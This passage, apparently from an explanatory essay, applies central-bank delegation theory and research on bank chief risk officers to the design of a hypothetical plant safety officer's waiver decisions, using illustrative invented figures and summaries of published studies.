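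In this case, management learns nothing from a month of perfect strictness. The result changes if the strict officer is someone who puts more weight on safety rather than someone bound by a rule, as in Vickers (1986), *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*. Vickers calls a policymaker "dry" if he cares more about low inflation than low unemployment, and "wet" if the reverse is true. A dry policymaker may be able to prove that he is dry by deflating temporarily, because a wet one would lose too much by doing the same.

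Suppose the plant's officer is equally likely to have a weight of 3 (cautious) or 1 (ordinary). To prove that she is cautious, the officer with a weight of 3 must be stricter than the rule book by 0.12 in the first month, when she would otherwise have granted leniency of 0.31. This makes her worse off by 0.37 by her own measure, but being believed makes her better off by 0.83 in the second month. If the ordinary officer copied her, she would lose 0.56, which is also the most she could gain by it. She therefore grants leniency of 0.63, which reveals her weight. In the second month, the cautious officer relaxes and grants leniency of 0.33.

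Management now learns how cautious the officer is in a month, but her first decisions exaggerate her caution. Management cannot use theory to determine whether an officer is imitating a more cautious one or separating herself from a less cautious one, because these models usually allow both outcomes. Rogoff also warns that the models' predictions about the end of a term may depend on everyone knowing when it will end, which he thinks is seldom realistic. An officer who expects another post may stay strict until she leaves.

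#### Preferences that change

These models give the officer a fixed type, but Cukierman and Meltzer (1986) let the policymaker's weights drift over time in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*. He knows his current weights, but the public has to infer them from past money growth, which he controls imprecisely. People cannot immediately tell a lasting change in his weights from a control error, so they notice the change gradually. Cukierman and Meltzer define credibility as how quickly the public notices such a change.

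At the plant, suppose the officer's average leniency drifts by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that other influences on the monthly figure have a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of her average moves about a tenth of the way towards each new figure. Its standard error never falls below 0.31, however long she serves, whereas it would fall to 0.10 after 100 months if her average were fixed. After a lasting change in her behaviour, the estimate takes about seven months to move halfway to her new average, or about 14 months if the standard deviation of the other influences is doubled.

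Stable preferences can slow this down further. Cukierman and Meltzer find that credibility, in their sense, is lower when the policymaker's objectives are more stable, because people who rarely see a change are slow to believe one has happened. If an officer who has been strict for ten years became lenient, the teams might take some time to adjust their plans.

They also find that a policymaker may prefer imprecise control even when better methods are available. Imprecision lets him create surprise inflation when he cares unusually strongly about output, and leave the inevitable negative surprises for periods when he cares more about inflation. An officer could gain in the same way from a vague waiver log, so management has a reason to have somebody else design it.

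#### What to make public

*Transparency and Credibility* (Faust and Svensson, 1998) studies a central bank whose characteristics the public infers from the results of its policy. When the public can see the bank's intentions more clearly, the bank's reputation depends more on what it does, and it behaves more moderately. Society generally gains from full transparency about intentions, though the bank often does not. But if the public can observe the bank's peculiar goals directly, the bank has no reputation to protect, and the outcome is the worst of those the paper considers.

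The two-month example with a committed officer gives a similar result. If the teams know from the start which officer they have, management's loss over the two months is 2.00 with the ordinary officer and 1.00 with the committed one, or 1.50 on average. If they don't know, the losses are 0.94 and 1.39, an average of 1.17. The teams' uncertainty makes the committed officer less effective in the second month, but this matters less than the ordinary officer's good behaviour in the first month.

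If management could select a committed officer and prove her commitment to the teams, management's loss would be 1.00, so secrecy is useful only when management has to take whichever officer it gets. Management can publish her decisions and the reasons for them without removing her incentive to behave well, but publishing a reliable test of her caution would remove it. D'Amato and Pistoresi show in *La Riservatezza del Banchiere Centrale è un Bene o un Male?* that one version of the argument for secrecy, based on Vickers's model, also depends on how much the strict type loses by separating and on the public's initial beliefs.

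### Evidence from central bank votes

Outsiders form settled opinions about policymakers. *In Fed Watchers' Eyes* (Istrefi, 2019) used newspaper and financial coverage to classify 130 members of the US Federal Open Market Committee who served between 1960 and 2015. The press saw about 70 per cent of them as consistent hawks or doves. The others switched sides or never acquired a clear reputation. These perceptions matched tendencies in members' preferred interest rates, but a member's preferred rate reflects her view of the economy as well as the weights she gives to inflation and unemployment.

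In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) looked for signalling in 1,246 votes by 27 members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee at 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. Their model predicts that every new member will vote more strictly at first to build a reputation, and that doves will do so more than hawks, because they care more about the output that low inflation expectations make possible.

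The probability that a member voted for the higher of the two interest rates under discussion fell by 9.2 percentage points after her first 18 meetings, allowing for differences between members and between meetings. Most of the change came after the first year. But Hansen and McMahon do not treat this as proof of signalling, because a change in expertise could produce the same pattern. A hawk who learns to read the economy better will rely more on what she sees and less on her leaning towards high rates, so she will vote for them less often even though her preferences are the same. In one example, this alone reduces the probability by about 9 points.

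Hansen and McMahon therefore estimated expertise and strictness separately. They used futures prices and a survey of financial institutions to measure what everyone expected before each meeting. A member with precise private information relies less on those expectations, whereas a stricter member leans towards the higher rate whatever the expectations are. They express strictness as a cut-off, the odds in favour of an inflationary economy that a member requires before she votes for the higher rate. A member with a cut-off of 1 votes for the rate that suits whichever state of the economy is more likely.

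| Members | Cut-off in first 18 meetings | Cut-off afterwards | Equivalent probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 3.17 | 47% and 76% |
| More averse to inflation | 0.33 | 1.58 | 25% and 61% |
| More tolerant of inflation | 1.52 | 11.22 | 60% and 92% |

Expertise hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from the cut-offs. A new dove and an experienced hawk both needed to be about 60 per cent sure, so they were about equally strict. Comparing a new officer with a long-serving colleague could mislead management in the same way, and management might learn little from a six-month review about how she will behave in her third year.

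The evidence for the average shift is stronger than the evidence that doves changed more. Hansen and McMahon sorted members into the two groups by their later votes, so a member who happened to vote for low rates late in her term would count as a dove and appear to have changed a lot. The difference between the groups remains under several other classifications, but those also rely on votes. The average shift doesn't depend on the grouping, and it remains when Hansen and McMahon leave out the committee's first 18 meetings, when members might have been protecting the new institution's reputation.

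New members may also hold back to fit in. Experienced members of the Bank's committee were 16 percentage points more likely to dissent than new ones. Johnson and colleagues, cited by Hansen and McMahon, found that regional presidents on the US committee became more hawkish towards the end of their tenure, and attributed this to the chair's pressure for consensus. Hansen and McMahon think such pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation at the Bank, which encourages members to disagree. At a plant where everyone defers to the production director, a new officer might approve more waivers than she thinks right, so her early record would understate her caution.

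Early strictness can reduce wrong decisions. In simulations of a committee like the Bank's, members with the estimated early cut-offs made an average of 4.0 wrong decisions in five years, compared with 6.3 if new members voted like experienced ones. Hansen and McMahon conclude that committees should replace members regularly and publish individual votes. The benefit came from outside members, who were more neutral when new and dovish once experienced. Internal members were already hawkish, so early strictness made them too strict.

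Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, used the Bank's votes to separate members' beliefs about the economy from their preferences, and found that both affect votes. In their estimates, internal members assess the economy more precisely and are more hawkish. But in an earlier version, *How Experts Decide* (2013), the differences in preferences become very small if members are assumed to vote strategically. A strategic member recognizes that her vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and considers what a split would reveal about their information. The same votes can therefore imply large or small differences in caution, depending on how the analyst thinks members reason.

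Forecasts are another source of evidence. The economists King and Lu used professional forecasts of US inflation to infer how much commitment people thought policymakers had, and found evidence that policymakers lacked commitment before 1980 and had it afterwards. Management could similarly ask the teams each month how many waivers they expect. The answers would show whether the officer's appointment had changed the expectations that cause the commitment problem, but they would not reveal her true weight.

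The Bank's analysts can compare nine people's votes on the same question at the same meeting, but a plant with one officer has no such comparison. Management could create one by asking a colleague from another site to decide a sample of the officer's requests without seeing her answers. If half the requests in a bad year were dangerous, an ordinary colleague would also refuse 60 per cent, and management would see that the officer was no stricter than he was. If she refused more than he did, she might be more cautious, or she might know more because she had inspected the pump.

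## Checking the design against banks and central banks

Banks and governments have made such appointments for decades. Many large banks have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the company while her colleagues earn bonuses for taking it. Many governments let central banks set interest rates, and these banks are supposed to care more about inflation than ministers do. The figures for the plant, and for other examples without a named source, are again calculated from invented values.

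### Bank risk officers and the financial crisis

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether US banks with stronger risk management took less risk. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

They used company filings to build a yearly index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six items concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay, excluding shares and options, compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any of its independent directors has worked in finance, and whether it met more often than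 the average committee that year. They combined the six items into one number using principal component analysis, which weights the items so that the number captures as much of their variation as possible.

The main measure of risk is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was lower by 13.2 per cent of that average, enough to reduce a 4.7 per cent fall to about 4.1 per cent. Comparing companies with one another, instead of each company with itself over time, gives a smaller difference of 5.4 per cent. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

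It is less clear how they managed this. In the July 2010 version of the paper, companies with a higher index held fewer private mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In the 2012 version, neither difference is statistically significant once the economists account for the fact that the very largest companies hold disproportionately more of both.

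### Whether the officer reduces the risk

A cautious company might both promote its risk officer and avoid risky business. In the plant's terms, its ω is high, and the officer may add nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. They also describe an opposite hedging channel, in which a company that intends to take large risks strengthens its controls. The most exposed companies then have the strongest officers, so a simple comparison understates what the officers achieve.

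The analysis relates each year's risk to the previous year's index and compares each company with itself, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a company's attitude to risk can also change. After a bad year, it might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time.

The economists used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to look for such reactions. Companies with unusually high tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, and their index was lower from 1999 to 2009. Companies apparently keep to their habits even after heavy losses. This makes a sudden change of attitude a less likely explanation of the main result, but also implies that lasting habits affect both risk and risk management.

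They also used two statistical techniques to isolate the effect of the index. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, explain that one uses the average change in the index at similar companies to predict each company's own. A private change of attitude at one company should not affect that prediction, but the test could fail if a campaign by regulators led all the similar companies to promote their risk officers and cut their risks together. The other technique predicts the current index from the company's own history, at least three years back, and accounts for the influence of past risk.

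Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result, though they believe attitudes and controls both matter and are very hard to separate. In the first version of their paper, from January 2010, they estimated risk and risk management jointly and found a smaller effect, which they took as consistent with company culture having an influence.

Even if the officers caused all of the reduction, the index does not measure their caution, because a reckless officer on a high salary would score as well as a strict one. Rank and pay show how much influence an officer has, so they are closer to γ, her independence in the earlier model, than to her weight w.

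### Risk officers and derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They studied the derivatives that banks held between 1995 and 2010. Their sample was the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Many banks appointed chief risk officers during these years, and the sociologists found that those banks went on to hold more new, complex and untested derivatives.

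The first of the two reasons they propose is that the officers had their own aim, to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk. According to the American Sociological Association, the officers thought that a wide margin of safety did not serve shareholders, and saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

An officer like this treats a limit as a target. In the earlier example, capping leniency at 1 lowered the average to 0.41. But an officer who thought her job was to use the whole allowance would grant 1.00 every month, whatever the shock. The teams would plan on it, and management's loss would be 3.00, higher than the 2.50 under a flat ban.

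The other reason is moral licensing, the psychologists' term for people feeling freer to do something bad after doing something good. According to a University of Toronto account, Pernell suggests that having a senior risk post led other managers to think somebody else was already dealing with risk, so they had less reason to police their own behaviour.

If production managers relax once there is an officer, the effect could outweigh everything she does herself. Suppose the managers stop 70 of every 100 dangerous requests, so 30 go ahead. An officer is then appointed who catches half of the requests that the managers let through. If the managers carry on as before, 15 go ahead. If they relax and stop only 30, then 70 reach her and 35 go ahead, five more than with no officer. She would have to catch at least 57 per cent of what reaches her to make up for their relaxing.

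A bank that plans to expand its trading has a good reason to hire a risk officer first, so an increase in derivatives after an appointment does not prove that the officer caused it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives trading operations had a higher risk management index the following year, as this explanation predicts.

### When the law required an officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law of 2010, let researchers study officers whom banks had not chosen to appoint. Regulations under the Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer by January 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the change in risk at companies that had to create the post with the change at companies that already had it. Other new regulations should have affected both groups alike, so any difference in how their risk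 changed should be due to the officer.

Only 23 companies were large enough throughout, and 19 of them already had an officer, so the estimate depends on the other four. Risk, measured by daily variation in the share price, fell in both groups after the law. It fell less at the four, and the gap equalled 23 per cent of median risk. But risk had risen more during the crisis at the companies that already had officers, so it had further to fall there. When the economists leave out 2008 and 2009, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

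They also planned to compare companies just above the $50 billion line with companies just below it, but they found only three usable companies near it, a problem Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) mention again in a later summary. They were able to make this comparison for board risk committees, which the law required from $10 billion upwards, and found no effect. The published article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, finds no evidence that either the officers or the committees changed bank risk.

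With only four companies, the test could easily miss a real benefit. It is also weak evidence about companies that want an officer, since a company that appoints one only when the law requires it may give her no power.

### Standing and presence

These findings can all be true, because a company can have a risk officer without giving her high standing. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, companies had a risk officer in 80.6 per cent of the yearly observations, but she was among the five best-paid executives in only 20.5 per cent of them. A study of whether companies have a risk officer therefore mostly describes officers without that standing, who were about three in four.

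Suppose a bank with no officer loses 4.7 per cent on its worst days. A powerful officer lowers this to 4.2 per cent, and a weak one raises it to 5.0 per cent because her colleagues become less careful. If three officers in four are weak, banks with officers lose 4.8 per cent on average. A study comparing banks with and without officers would then find that officers increase risk, even though a study comparing officers by their standing would find that stronger officers reduce it.

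The studies also count officers differently. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli include chief credit officers and chief lending officers responsible for the whole company, so every company in their sample had a risk officer by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues count only executives with "risk" in their titles. Even officers with the same title may do different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some who wanted to be expert voices in major decisions and others who wanted to build risk into the bank's performance measures.

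Other research fits the idea that standing matters. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer mortgage defaults at lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay. But well-run companies might both give risk managers more standing and get better results for other reasons. A more direct test would use one sample and one measure of risk to compare companies that created a weak post, created a strong one, or strengthened an existing one.

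### When traders are no longer deterred

*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models how even an independent risk manager can fail. A trader chooses between two assets with the same expected value, one of them riskier. A public signal indicates which asset is more likely to succeed. The trader earns a larger bonus if the riskier asset succeeds and loses nothing if either fails, so he is tempted to choose it even when the signal favors the other. The risk manager then learns how much capital the purchase would tie up, and approves it if her own expected reward exceeds that cost.

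She influences the trader because she is more likely to refuse an asset that the signal counts against. Suppose that the signal is right with probability p and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let B be the trader's bonus for success with the riskier asset divided by his bonus for success with the other, and let b be the same ratio for the risk manager's reward. When b is 1, her reward for a success with either asset is 1. The trader follows the signal as long as

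B < (p/(1 − p))²/b.

If every purchase went through automatically, he would follow the signal only if B were less than p/(1 − p). With p at 0.7, the limit on B is 2.3 without a risk manager and 5.4 with one whose reward is the same for both assets. If success with the riskier asset doubles her reward, the limit falls to 2.7, so she has almost no effect. If her reward is the same for both assets but the signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, the limit is 2.25.

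The model therefore predicts failure when traders' bonuses rise steeply with profit, when the risk manager shares in the gains, when the assets become riskier, and when information is poor. In principle, the bank can prevent this by charging more for capital when the signal about an asset is unfavorable. Landier and colleagues note that the Swiss bank UBS instead passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it. The remedy also weakens when the bank bases its charges on market prices at a time when investors demand unusually little for bearing risk.

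The trader might also buy the risk manager's approval with a favour, such as the prospect of a well-paid job on the trading floor. Suppose B is 4 and the risk manager's reward is flat. The trader's expected bonus is 0.49 if he follows the signal and 0.36 if he ignores it, so he follows it. But if he ignores it and offers her a favour worth 0.45 for her approval, his expected gain net of the favour is 0.56, so he chooses the wrong asset even though she is still as independent on paper.

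The refusal rate alone is a poor guide to whether the arrangement works, because it can rise when the people the risk manager is supposed to restrain stop taking her into account. With flat pay and p at 0.7, she refuses 30 per cent of purchases when the trader follows the signal and 50 per cent when he always proposes the riskier asset.

### When the chief executive ignores the officer

In the other kind of failure, the officer objects and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. *Why Risk Managers?* (Kishore, 2018) first explains why banks separate risk managers from traders. A trader will work hard only if his bonus rises steeply with results, but such a bonus also makes him prefer risky investments. A risk manager doesn't do the trader's work, so his pay can be flatter, which lets him choose the better investment.

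A problem arises if the officer is risk-averse about her own pay, which is different from minding harm. If the worst result leaves the bank with too little money to pay her a fixed wage, her pay must vary with the results, and she needs extra pay to accept the variation. The safe project's results vary less, so the cheapest contract for the bank leads her to recommend it too often. The chief executive knows this, and so always follows her when she recommends the risky project but sometimes ignores her when she recommends the safe one.

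Suppose a safe project earns 20, while a risky one earns 100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The bank should choose the risky project if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being good, but the risk manager recommends the safe one whenever the chance is below 40 per cent. If all chances are equally likely, the projects she rejects have an average chance of 20 per cent, so the chief executive would gain nothing on average by ignoring her. If a good risky project earns 200 instead and her cutoff stays the same, ignoring her raises the average result from 20 to 40, even though she is right about a quarter of the projects she rejects.

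Kishore finds that a chief executive is more likely to ignore the risk manager when successful risky investments are very profitable and the manager is moderately risk-averse. If she is only slightly risk-averse, her advice needs little correction, and if she is severely risk-averse, paying her to bear more risk costs too much. He suggests that this happened before the 2008 crisis, when mortgage securities were earning high profits. He names risk managers at Lehman Brothers, HBOS, Freddie Mac and Merrill Lynch whose warnings were ignored, but these are anecdotes, and he does not test the model on data.

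A chief executive may also never hear the warning. In another version of the model, two risk managers have each seen bad news, and the chief executive will change course only if both report it. A manager whose report contradicts the chief executive's own information may lose her job. If each manager expects the other to keep quiet, both will, because reporting alone would put her job at risk without changing the decision. This can happen even when the bank has designed their contracts to encourage them to speak.

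If a plant's officer can only advise, the commitment problem also returns, because the teams expect decisions to reflect the weight that management, rather than the officer, gives to safety. A penalty for overriding her, like the one in Lohmann's arrangement, would help.

An appointer could look for several signs of these failures.

| Failure | Before the appointment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses outweigh the threat of refusal | Managers earn far more from risky successes than from safe ones | Risky proposals and refusals both rise |
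| The officer shares the gains | Her bonus depends on output or profit | Refusals become rarer as profits rise |
| Managers buy her approval | Former safety staff hold well-paid production jobs | She approves unusual requests shortly before such a move |
| The chief executive ignores her | Her terms let her advise but not refuse | Projects go ahead over her objections, most often in profitable years |
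| Safety staff keep quiet | People who raised objections lost their jobs or promotions | Staff say after an accident that they had known of the danger |

None of these signs depends on knowing her caution weight, and the ones in the middle column need no track record from her.

### Central bank independence and inflation

Central banks have a longer record. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent on the paper's scale, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were the least independent.

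Independence showed no relation to the average level or the variability of economic growth. This fits Rogoff's argument badly, because a strict officer should let more of each shock through to output. At the plant, replacing management with the best officer raises the standard deviation of output from 1.00 to 1.31. One explanation is that countries face shocks of different sizes, which might hide such an effect in a sample of 16. Alesina and Gatti (1995) suggested that an independent bank also removes the swings in output that come from changes of government. A third explanation is that independent banks may have kept to a low-inflation policy without being any less willing to respond to shocks, which would resemble full commitment at the plant.

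The relation also depends on the sample and on how independence is measured. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often. A fixed legal term may give a governor little protection if governments keep dismissing governors, though high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) covered more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found no general relation. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in only a minority of them.

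### Whether the public's dislike of inflation explains both

A country whose people hate inflation may both make its central bank independent and vote for governments that keep inflation low. The central bank would then get credit for low inflation that came from the voters' preferences. Similarly, a bank's risk officer might get credit for results that came from the company's culture.

The plant's equations show how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose one plant has an ω of 1 and decides on waivers itself, while another has an ω of 3 and appoints an officer who shares that weight. Average leniency is 1.00 at the first plant and 0.33 at the second. The difference comes entirely from the plants' weights, since the second plant would be just as strict without the officer.

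Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, made a version of this objection. He argued that central banks keep inflation low when they have political support, and that this support comes mainly from the financial sector. Once he controlled for how strongly the financial sector opposed inflation, central bank independence no longer helped explain inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, studied 62 countries and also found that independence mattered little compared with factors such as openness to trade.

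Hayo (1998), in *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability*, used surveys from European countries to study public attitudes directly. People in countries with low inflation were more sensitive to rises in it. But they might have become more sensitive because of decades of stable prices under an independent bank, so the surveys cannot show whether the sensitivity or the low inflation came first.

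Following one country through a change in the law avoids some of these difficulties, because public attitudes rarely change overnight. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, 2010) compares the yields of ordinary government bonds with those of bonds that compensate investors for inflation. Before 1997, economic news changed the compensation that investors required for inflation many years ahead. Afterwards it hardly did. The argument for a strict officer depends on delegation changing what people expect, and this is some of the best evidence that it does. But Britain had also just elected a new government, and the people who took control of interest rates at the Bank were not necessarily more cautious than the ministers they replaced.

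### Measuring independence and caution separately

The usual indices of central bank independence combine independence and caution in a single score. On the index by Cukierman and his co-authors, a bank scores higher if its governor is secure in office, but also if the law makes price stability its main goal. In the earlier model, this amounts to adding γ and w.

Levieuge and Lucotte (2014), in *A Simple Empirical Measure of Central Banks' Conservatism*, estimated caution on its own by comparing how much inflation and output vary. A bank that minds inflation more lets output vary more to keep inflation steady. The plant's equations show why this could work. The officer's leniency varies with ε/(1 + w) and output with wε/(1 + w), so the standard deviation of output divided by that of leniency is w. This ratio is 1 if management decides and 1.9 with the best officer.

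The calculation fails if something else disturbs output. Suppose the officer has a weight of 1, and that power cuts she cannot offset add 1 to the variance of output. The ratio then rises to 1.41, so she looks stricter than she is. Any measure based on results has this weakness, since countries differ in their shocks as well as in their central bankers.

Levieuge and Lucotte, with Pradines-Jobet, extended the measure to 73 countries for 1980 to 2012. In *Central Banks' Preferences and Banking Sector Vulnerability* (2019), they found that banking systems were more fragile where central banks put more weight on inflation. They attribute this to such central banks paying too little attention to financial risks. If they are right, an organisation that appoints someone for her strictness about one kind of harm should check that she doesn't neglect another.

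### Which links have been tested

| Link in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Handing over a decision changes what people expect | British bond yields after 1997 support it, as do forecasts of US inflation. The bank studies do not measure expectations. |
| Organisations with more independent officers suffer less harm | Found for inflation in industrial countries and for tail risk at US banks. Culture may explain part or all of it. |
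| Creating the post is enough | The legal requirement had no detectable benefit, but the test of officers rests on four companies. Banks that appointed officers held more risky derivatives. |
| A stricter officer responds less to shocks | The comparison of 16 countries shows no sign of it, though it measured independence instead of strictness. |
| Appointing someone more cautious, with the same powers, leaves the organisation better off by its own standard | Not tested. It would require the organisation's own weight as well as the officer's. |
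| An organisation unsure of the officer's weight should choose a stricter pool | Not tested. |

The last two links are the hardest to test because none of these studies measures an officer's true caution weight. The bank studies record her title, rank and pay. The central bank studies record laws, dismissals and economic results. Those that use individual votes still have to separate a member's preferences from her view of the economy. Comparing officers from stricter and milder backgrounds, in posts with the same powers, would come closer to testing Rogoff's argument than comparing organisations with and without an officer.
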